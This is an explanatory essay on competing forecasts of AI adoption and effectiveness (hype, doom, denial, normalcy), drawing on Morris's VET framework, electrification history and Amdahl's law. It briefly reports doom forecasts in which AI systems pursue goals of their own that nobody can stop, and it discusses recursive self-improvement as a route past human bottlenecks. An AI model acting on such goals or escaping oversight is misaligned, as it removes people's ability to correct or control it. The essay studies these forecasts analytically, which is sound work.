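# Forecasts of how fast AI will be adopted and how well it will work, and what slow diffusion implies for policy

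## What do hype, doom, denial and normalcy forecasts say about AI?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how capable AI systems will become, how widely people will use them and what effects that use will have. Public argument mostly concerns capability. But two forecasters can agree on how next year's systems will score in tests and still disagree about almost everything else, because they differ on how well those systems will do ordinary work and how readily people and institutions will adopt them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI with electricity and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. Theirs is the best-known "normalcy" forecast, and the rival forecasts are known as hype, doom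 and denial.

In a hypothetical accounting office, twenty people keep books, prepare tax returns and audit small firms. The four kinds of forecast differ on what that office will look like in the autumn of 2031.

In a hype forecast, hardly anyone at the office still does accounts by 2031. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would soon match people on most professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him naming "an accountant" among the workers whose tasks AI will mostly take over "within the next 12 to 18 months". That deadline falls in August 2027 at the latest, so by 2031 the office would have had four years to shrink or find other work, and its clients would presumably be getting better accounts for less money. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, compared the prediction with a 2025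 Thomson Reuters report, which found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on document review and routine analysis but seeing only marginal productivity gains. The report gives some idea of how much the office's work would have to change, though findings from 2025 can't refute a forecast about 2027.

A doom forecast starts from the same capabilities, and office work may look the same for a while, but the main concern is catastrophe. The forecast is that people will then use powerful systems to build weapons or commit serious cybercrime, or that the systems will pursue goals of their own and nobody will be able to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would almost certainly end in human extinction.

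The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose views are the standard example of denial, expect the accountants to still have jobs, but worse ones. In *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), Hanna says AI won't take your job but "will make your job shittier". On this view, staff end up supervising chatbots, or employers lay them off and rehire them as gig workers. In the office of 2031, badly paid contractors would correct the errors in plausible ledgers produced by software.

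In a normalcy forecast, most of the twenty are still there. They have handed routine tasks to AI one at a time, as it proved dependable at each, and they spend more hours telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of all jobs to consist of this kind of control. They also expect errors to persist, and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, agrees that they might. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups' joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, says that at the end of 2029 AI might still regularly fail at everyday tasks such as filing a person's taxes.

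### Adoption, effectiveness and trajectory

Adoption is the decision of a person, team or organisation to use a technology. An accounting firm adopts AI when its partners decide to use it. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises and work, organisations and rules change to fit the technology. For accountants, that might mean new ways of charging clients once hours are no longer a good measure of the work, and audit standards that specify who is responsible for a model's mistakes. Diffusion happens in stages, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go.

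Intensity of use is the share of people's time or work that involves a technology, and it can stay low while the number of users rises. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Those figures are two years old, but it is still possible for many people to use AI while using it very little. For example, if everyone in an office has used a chatbot only once, to ask about a tax rule, they all count as users even though almost none of their work involves AI.

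The remaining terms come from Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. Morris (2026), in *VET*, treats effectiveness as a matter of accuracy and reliability. Accuracy covers how often a system errs and how badly. Reliability covers whether it performs consistently and declines tasks it can't do well. She argues that both are more informative when compared with a stated baseline, usually a typical or an expert human doing the same task, and that few uses require perfection. The baseline can still mislead if it is only an average. A system might file 99 of 100 invoices correctly and outperform a junior employee, but get the other one wrong in a way no junior would, with nothing in the output to flag the error. The Asterisk statement allows for this combination of good average performance and worst-case behavior far worse than any human's.

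Morris divides trajectory, the expected speed of change, into three parts. The technical trajectory is how fast AI systems improve. The adoption trajectory is how fast individuals, companies and governments build them into their lives and work. The impact trajectory is how fast society changes as a result.

Impact can lag even where adoption is complete, and Morris explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can speed up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Say AI can help with 60% of the time an audit takes, and the other 40% goes on waiting for the client's documents and on the partner's own judgement. Make the first part ten times faster and the audit finishes about 2.2 times sooner. Make it instantaneous and the figure is still only 2.5. (The shares are invented; Morris's own example is drug discovery, where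 AI can find candidate molecules quickly and patient trials stay slow.)

### The VET framework

VET stands for valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Morris published the framework in June 2026 to promote AI literacy by helping the public and policymakers check claims about AI in American news and social media. Valence is how positive or negative a speaker is about AI. She includes in it the effects people expect, their attitudes to related matters such as privacy or capitalism, and any good or bad motives they ascribe to the AI itself. Only the expected effects really matter for a forecast, since someone can loathe technology companies and still predict that their products will work.

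The table sets out the four positions, with Morris's single dimension of trajectory split into its parts.

| Forecast | Valence | Effectiveness | Technical trajectory | Adoption trajectory | Impact trajectory | A named proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | High | Fast | Fast | Fast, towards abundance | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI |
| Doom | Negative | High | Fast | Not specified separately | Fast, up to extinction | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
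| Denial | Negative | Low | Slow | Often too fast for the quality | Harm now, little benefit | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | "Relatively slow", according to Morris | Slow | Slow, over decades | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Morris also lists the investor Vinod Khosla and Elon Musk under hype. Musk has predicted that work and money will become irrelevant within about a decade. She lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's systems, under doom. The psychologist Gary Marcus is under denial, though his position is narrower than Bender and Hanna's. He thinks the current technical approach will never succeed and would instead build explicit knowledge and logic into the machines. The normalcy row also includes the roboticist Rodney Brooks and economists who expect AI to replace labour slowly or to create as many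 jobs as it removes.

The framework is useful mainly because it separates speed from the other dimensions of a forecast. Morris thinks an earlier scheme by Gilardi and colleagues would have classed normalcy as "balanced risk", as if it were simply the sensible middle. Treating trajectory as a separate dimension shows that normalcy makes a strong and contestable claim about pace.

Morris's diagram merges two of these dimensions, effectiveness and trajectory, into one axis of a two-by-two grid because, she says, they usually go together. The other axis is valence. She acknowledges that normalcy is an exception. Denial looks like another, since its proponents fear the rapid spread of things that don't work.

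### Where the labels strain

Morris's description of normalcy fits least well on its technical trajectory, which she calls relatively slow. As evidence against it, she cites recent AI results in mathematics, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of its ability to find security flaws, and the laboratories' pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The original essay likewise argues that impacts will be slow however much anyone speeds up progress in AI methods. In the Asterisk statement, they accept that by 2027 or 2028 AI could match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading developers were reporting when it was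 written. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore compatible with their forecast. Morris's other evidence, on layoffs and slower hiring in software, is more relevant because it concerns adoption and impact.

Her reading has some support. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that researchers are close to recursive self-improvement, and the essay lists reasons why methods might advance slowly, such as the field's tendency to herd around popular ideas. They concede in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They also agree in the joint statement that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Strong AGI means artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning new work, and do it just as well, faster and more cheaply. So faster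 progress in the laboratory doesn't undermine their forecast unless it leads to strong AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that they are sceptics. By "normal" they mean that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, one that spreads across most of the economy and needs many further inventions to produce its benefits. The guide adds that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that their expectations for labour seem to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the question. In the long run they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as industrial machines took over most physical ones. Morris describes normalcy as the view that AI will not radically disrupt society and that nobody needs to act urgently, and she worries that it breeds complacency. Her description may fit how some readers take the essay,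 which Narayanan and Kapoor call a prescription as well as a prediction, but it understates the change they expect.

Denial forecasts can seem contradictory. Morris points out that many of their arguments treat AI as both ineffective and likely to spread too fast. *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, an earlier typology published in Noema, makes the same complaint about critics who think AI is unreal and must be stopped at all costs. Bender answered this complaint in passing on the podcast *All Tomorrows*, saying that the claims about the technology are fake but "the harms are real."

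I think the answer works, at least as a matter of logic.

Firms buy software based on what their managers believe about it and how much they hope to save, and either can far exceed what the software delivers. *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) describes the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 because a face-recognition search had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a thief. The harm came from both the system's error and the police's decision to rely on it. Denial and normalcy disagree about how well the market prevents such harm. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normalcy view, expect market forces to provide most of the control over AI, because error-prone systems are bad for business. Bender and Hanna see sellers profiting and managers cutting staff while the errors harm workers and the public. Which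 view is right about an accounting office depends on whether the person who buys the software also bears the consequences of its mistakes.

Individual people are even harder to classify. Morris cites "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as an example of hype. But she also lists him and Altman among the signatories of the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Angelo reports that in May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Suleyman, who made the hype forecast about accountants, also co-wrote a 2023 book that Morris cites on catastrophic misuse. Even Narayanan and Kapoor appear in two categories, since Morris cites a 2024 work of theirs under denial.

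Amodei's position is consistent because hype and doom share the same assumptions about how well AI will work and how fast it will be adopted. Someone who accepts those assumptions can give some probability to each outcome, which a single score for valence can't show. Hinton, for example, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and even 50% on different occasions, which leaves at least a 50% chance of something better.

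The camps are also hard to tell apart by their dates. The Asterisk signatories all thought the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people employed to do most things. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, so two of them thought it would more likely than not arrive after the accounting office of 2031.

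Morris chose the four names, and they are partly pejorative. "Hype" implies that the forecaster is exaggerating, and "denial" suggests a refusal to look at the evidence, so few people would apply either word to themselves. In the sections that follow, hype, doom, denial and normalcy refer only to sets of assumptions about how well AI works, how fast it spreads and how things turn out. One person can hold different sets at different times, or give some weight to several at once.

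## Will AI spread as slowly as earlier technologies?

The normalcy forecast depends mostly on its claim about speed, and that claim rests on the stages a new capability must pass through before it changes the economy. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a talk Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in July, lists four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation.

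### From a new model to a changed workplace

Methods are the models and the techniques for training them. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress in methods is slowed mainly by herding, in which researchers crowd around the same ideas. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to gain attention in fields that publish more. This is the weakest part of their argument, though the rest doesn't depend on it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated the field for most of a decade, and models have kept improving anyway.

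Products come next. Hardly anyone uses a language model on its own, so developers have to build products around it, such as the coding agents that let a model write, run and correct code for programmers. Building a good product requires knowledge of the work it is for, and much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but haven't written it down. In the accounting office, it might include which client's receipts always arrive late and which partner wants to see every unusual deduction. AI companies can't collect that from the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn such things sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy rules limit what firms can share. Narayanan concludes in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, that AI now "needs to learn by doing". If so, slow adoption also slows product development,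 because developers have fewer users to learn from.

Products also need a lot of ordinary engineering. The Knight essay says that a social network's recommendation system can need about a million lines of code, even with a general-purpose model at its core. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, replies that AI now writes much of this code, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own. That is a good reply about engineering, but someone still has to find out what the partner wants to see, even if AI writes the code.

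The risk of serious errors slows the learning further. A program can learn chess by losing a million games, but no client will let it learn tax law by losing a million disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor once listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, partly because people can check how those methods work. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic shows the danger of complex methods. It seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it got credit for predicting infections that doctors had already spotted.

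In early adoption, people have to find out what a product is good for and change their habits. Narayanan's favourite example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. He told O'Reilly that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users chose them on a given day, nearly a year after their release. But according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This weakens his example, because some apparently slow learning is just awkward design, which a company can fix in one release. An accountant, though, still has to find out for herself which answers need checking.

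Adaptation means rearranging work, firms and law around the technology. Narayanan thinks this is the slowest stage and that it has barely begun, even in software. He speculates that if coding agents could write enormous programs without filling them with bugs, each team might have software made for its own needs, and the world might need few software companies. Nobody knows whether he is right, so firms will have to find out by trial and error. Law and institutions can take even longer to change. A better model doesn't change the rules on who may sign an audit, for example. The guide notes that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious.

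### Forty years of factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that adaptation takes decades is the electrification of factories. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, as History News Network recounts. A single steam engine then drove a whole factory through shafts and belts, all running at the same speed, and builders stacked the floors around the engine. Owners who switched to electricity typically replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little.

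The economic historian Paul David (1990) used this episode to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He found that in 1899 electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

The large gains arrived in the 1920s, after factories began giving each machine its own motor. A machine no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange the building in the order of production. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity saved energy, but that getting more output from the same capital and labour was more important. Owners also had to change how they hired and trained people, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. The benefits showed up clearly in productivity about 40 years after Thomas Edison's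 first central power station.

Forty years is probably too long an estimate for AI, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the mechanism. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation for the delay, which is largely that it didn't pay to replace factories that still worked. That barely applies to software, because an accounting firm can adopt AI without replacing its building. The need to experiment is a better parallel. Accountants today don't know how to organise a firm around AI, just as factory owners in 1900 didn't know how to lay out an electric factory. Experimenting should be easier for accountants, though, because a firm can change how it uses software in a week and change it back if it doesn't like the result.

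Critics have also questioned whether electricity is the right comparison. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper that extends David's argument, defends the comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a harder objection, that AI may not belong with any earlier technology because it imitates thinking, while the others helped people think or act. History can't settle this, since no earlier machine did general intellectual work. Yet the same paper calls Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

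### Two decades of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a more recent test that involves AI. The Knight essay compares them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within hours. Cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data for the next version. But each round has to happen on real roads, and a company can't add many more cars while the software might kill someone. The process took over two decades.

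Developers learned some things that would have been hard to anticipate in a laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another, annoying people in the flats next door.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to current AI needing far more examples than a person does. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that teenagers need only a few months of occasional practice to learn to drive, and that some can get by after 10 to 20 hours. The team argues that a more data-efficient system would learn faster, and it sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level.

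This is right about learning, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe. Serious crashes are rare per mile, so it takes many miles to show that a car has fewer of them than human drivers do, however quickly it learned. Examiners can pass a teenager after a short test because they already know roughly how people drive and how they fail. They have no such experience with a new kind of driver, and one fault in its software could affect every car in the fleet. Greater data efficiency would therefore remove only part of the delay. The remaining delay depends on how bad an error can be, so driving is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in copywriting, for example.

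### How bottlenecks limit the gains

Even where AI works well and people use it, Amdahl's law limits the gains. If AI does 30% of a process ten times as fast, the whole process runs only 1.37 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before.

Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the program well enough to take responsibility for it. Coding agents mainly speed up the second part, which he estimates was only about a third of the work to begin with. If that part became ten times faster, the whole job would go 1.43 times as fast. He adds that the other parts may be growing, since people have to understand all the new code. If checking it added a tenth of the original working time, the overall speed-up would fall to 1.25 times.

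These figures assume that AI's share of the work stays the same, and that is exactly what people disagree about.

| Share of the work AI can do | Speed-up if AI does it ten times faster | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does 30% of a job, a better model is almost useless to the firm because the remaining 70% limits the pace, but when AI does 99%, a better model makes an enormous difference. Someone who expects AI to take on nearly every part of a job will therefore expect a long period of modest gains followed by very rapid change, and the modest gains so far don't disprove that forecast.

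A firm can also get around a bottleneck by reorganising. If accountants have to wait for a client's documents during an audit, they could get permission to read the client's books directly. Factories gained from electricity in much the same way. But these changes require new contracts, new habits and sometimes new laws. The guide adds that earlier technology has already sped up many of the easy parts of office work, so the remaining bottlenecks tend to be hard to remove.

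### Arguments for faster spread with today's AI

People can use AI on devices they already own, whereas factory owners had to buy motors to use electric power. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has removed one source of delay, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that giving people access to a tool doesn't rearrange their work. They also think the comparison with other apps is unfair, because Instagram was of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Netflix began as a subscription service with a small catalogue. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead compares AI with smartphones, search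 and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. That seems the right comparison for personal use, since a person can start using search without asking anybody. It is much less convincing for an audit firm, which needs the agreement of its partners, clients and regulators.

The AI Futures Project replies that people may start using AI before their institutions do. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of the project's writers, himself a doctor, finds the number believable. Doctors can do this without their hospital buying anything or holding a meeting. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures presumably differ because the questions or samples were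 different. A doctor who consults a chatbot in private has adopted AI without changing how the hospital works, so this kind of use can grow quickly and still have limited effects.

Competition could also speed up adoption. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look too much at cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and people kept asking it factual questions. Second Thoughts describes how nimble start-ups, or firms that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might use AI more freely and drive careful competitors out of business across the economy.

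Self-driving cars are evidence against this, at least where errors can kill. The Knight essay compares four companies. Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though the essay leaves open how much these will hurt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, which is plausible for Cruise because it lost its licence. But companies don't need a licence to run a chatbot. Competition will probably speed up adoption most where mistakes do little harm, or where the harm falls on someone other than the seller.

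Competition can also produce a lot of adoption with little benefit. If every law firm uses AI to write longer briefs, each has to keep up with the others, and the courts may just have more to read. The guide describes such arms races in law and scientific research. Competition doesn't guarantee fast adoption either, since factories competed with one another in 1900 and electrification still took decades.

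The AI Futures Project also argues that AI can have large effects without wide adoption or many hours of use. It is most concerned with adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. For example, a single official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session and affect the world economy. The group cites press reports that AI may have produced the tariff rates the Trump administration announced in April 2025, though the government denied this. It also cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025.

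The four-stage argument is about the ordinary economy, so it isn't a general reason for calm. The Knight essay excludes military AI from its analysis, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also accept that someone who wants to attack others with AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

### Could AI fit in like a new employee?

Other arguments that AI will spread quickly depend on something close to strong AGI. People had to rearrange factories to suit electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the job. Second Thoughts raises this as a likely objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is already partly true. A lawyer can consult a language model much as she would consult a paralegal, because both can follow ordinary instructions.

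In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy straight away, without waiting for it to reorganise, and real AGI could do the same. Patel thinks AGI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. A firm could also reduce the risk of choosing badly by copying an AI worker that had already proved itself instead of hiring a stranger.

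Tacit knowledge is an obstacle for current systems, since the partner's unwritten preferences aren't in the files. New employees don't find them there either, but they learn them by asking, making small mistakes and remembering the corrections. Strong AGI could by definition learn new work the same way, so this obstacle would mostly disappear.

Law is a better answer. An immigrant surgeon or auditor usually can't practise on the day she arrives, because she needs a licence and clients need someone they can hold responsible. AGI would raise the same questions about licensing and responsibility, and there is no established way to settle them. A firm might have one human sign off the work of a hundred AI accountants, but her time would then limit how much work they could complete, unless she signed without reading. Narayanan also warns against the phrase "drop-in replacement", because factory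 owners expected electricity to be one. That warning applies less to strong AGI, which, unlike a motor, could suggest a better layout for the factory, although the owner would still have to believe the suggestion and pay for the changes.

Patel concludes from the comparison with immigrants that the slow spread of today's AI is evidence that it isn't human-level, because human-level AI would spread quickly. He calls the usual talk of slow diffusion "cope". He had already argued on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that the largest American companies were holding back on language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike work out of them, not because their managers were stodgy.

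Patel's best evidence is a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small task in each lab. AI labs are paying for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, and he argues that they wouldn't bother if they expected models to pick up such skills on the job soon.

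He also compared the AI laboratories' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and put the revenue four orders of magnitude lower. That overstated the gap even then. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue alone had passed $20 billion in 2025, about a thousandth of $20 trillion. That is still very little for a technology that could supposedly replace most of those workers.

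A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site raises a good objection. Without Claude Code and other coding agents, Patel might have concluded that the best models were useless for serious programming. The models became valuable when engineers built the right product around them, and other professions may lack such a product rather than smarter models or braver managers.

Narayanan has moved partly towards Patel's view. In his July talk he suggested that people who try AI and fail may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't, and he cited his team's finding that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They still disagree about what happens next. If institutions are the main obstacle, better models will change little for a long time, but if the obstacle is that models can't learn on the job, the delay could end soon after they can. Patel thinks human-level learning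 on the job may take another 5 to 10 years, and he expects AGI within a decade or two. His forecast is therefore close to a normalcy forecast for the next few years but very different after that.

Watching workplaces that stay the same while the models improve could distinguish the two explanations. If use and output jump, limited capability was the obstacle. The rapid uptake of coding agents supports Patel's explanation, because programmers adopted them without new laws or a new kind of firm. That evidence would be stronger if software teams' overall work had sped up as much as their coding.

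### AI laboratories as their own first adopters

The AI Futures Project rejects a normalcy forecast mainly because it expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years. That process wouldn't have to wait for accountants or hospitals to adopt AI. AI laboratories have few regulators, know their own tools better than anyone, and can start using a new model as soon as it exists. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that "we might soon be able to build" a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has inside knowledge and an interest in the company's success.

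The laboratories' own figures for 2026 show very rapid adoption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities.

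The 80% figure is about code, and writing code is only part of research. The 26% figure is broader, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if it is accurate, it fits a modest acceleration of research. If 26% of the work took no time, the whole would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. This is only a rough guide, because a share of the work isn't quite the same as a share of the time. The growth from 1% to 26% in six months matters more than the level, because the gains become large if the share keeps rising towards 90%.

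There is also direct evidence against a takeoff so far. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers, so that they couldn't find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Progress at the frontier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, sped up in 2024 but then held steady at about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. The index will lag, however, because developers probably did much of the work on this year's models before AI led a quarter of anyone's research.

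Narayanan thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" obscures how hard the goal is. A laboratory could claim to have achieved it if a model proposed small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, but researchers have automated searches like that for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to AI research would be a completely different achievement. He expects AI to improve fastest where a computer can check the result, as with a model's speed or efficiency, and much more slowly where success depends on judgement. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give machines that ability, when human researchers have been trying for most of a century.

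In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to increase gradually rather than in one decisive moment. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but this is a small concession, because continuous growth can still be far too fast for anyone to adapt to.

If the loop does start, it would speed up the methods stage, but the other three would remain. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that AI that improves itself doesn't make companies reorganise any faster. It summarises this as "Recursive Technology ≠ Recursive Adoption", a line quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). The argument fails only if self-improvement leads to strong AGI or beyond, so that AI can take over the slow parts of the work as well. The AI Futures Project thinks it will, and that superintelligent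 systems could then help to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It admits that industry would be harder, because robots must be built and factories refitted, but doesn't think this would stop these systems.

The two sides differ most clearly on medicine. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. A superintelligent system might design an excellent drug in an afternoon, but people would still have to take it for years before anyone knew its long-term effects, unless regulators agreed to accept a computer's prediction instead.

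## How well does AI work outside tests?

Hype and doom forecasts assume that AI will soon do most work at least as well as a competent person. Normalcy forecasts predict useful systems that keep making mistakes, and denial forecasts predict bad systems that hardly improve. For the accounting office, the forecasts differ on how many tax returns AI would get right and whether anyone could find the wrong ones without redoing every return.

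### The case that AI works badly

Language models learn which words tend to follow others in an enormous body of text, then produce similar text. Bender and Hanna therefore call them "synthetic text-extruding machines". They think the fluent output creates an illusion of knowledge with no understanding behind it. According to Morris, they don't believe any computer system could have the richness of human intellect and experience.

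Their case is strongest as a point about readers, which doesn't depend on what counts as understanding. People judge expertise partly by how someone writes, because it is hard to write a fluent page about deferred tax without knowing some tax law. Fluency is a poorer guide with language models, because their wrong answers read as well as their right ones. A partner checking a model's work doesn't get the warning signs she would see in a confused junior's draft. The companies that sell the models also choose which test results to advertise. Impressive demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability, since a fluent system that often got things wrong could produce them too.

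Marcus rejects the approach of training one kind of neural network on ever more data with ever more computing power. He would add explicit rules. In bookkeeping, for example, debits must equal credits. Ordinary software with that rule built in never breaks it, but a model that learned the rule from examples may sometimes break it.

Recent results go against Marcus's prediction that the approach would stay weak. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models could answer about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Marcus could reply that explicit logic deserves some of the credit for recent progress, since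 coding agents pair a model with ordinary software that runs and tests the code the model writes. That is fair, but his view then becomes a claim about how AI systems should be designed, which is no reason to expect them to perform poorly.

None of this refutes Bender and Hanna's view of understanding, though a client hardly cares whether software understands tax if her return is correct. Morris also cites evidence that doctors working with AI diagnose better than doctors working alone, and that AI has found security flaws human experts had missed. She recommends judging AI against people instead of perfection, but that only helps if somebody has measured the error rates of both on the real work.

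### What a test score measures

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to judge. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, and many people took this as a sign that it could soon practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the exam overemphasises subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and underemphasises lawyers' practical skills.

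They think this bias runs through most AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Developers can easily score a model on sorting legal requests by area of law, because each request has a right answer. Court filings are harder to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating them would change the profession far more. Forecasts can have the same flaw. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. But the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the forecast is weak evidence of whether AI will replace anyone at work.

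Epic's sepsis tool failed in hospitals for a similar reason. Its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions, so the internal tests partly measured whether the tool could detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Hospitals needed it to flag sepsis before doctors suspected it. The tool also overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, which can cause harm if staff start to ignore the true ones. Its failure shows that a system can legitimately score well on a test that measures the wrong thing, but it isn't evidence that chatbots are bad at medicine, because the tool wasn't a language model.

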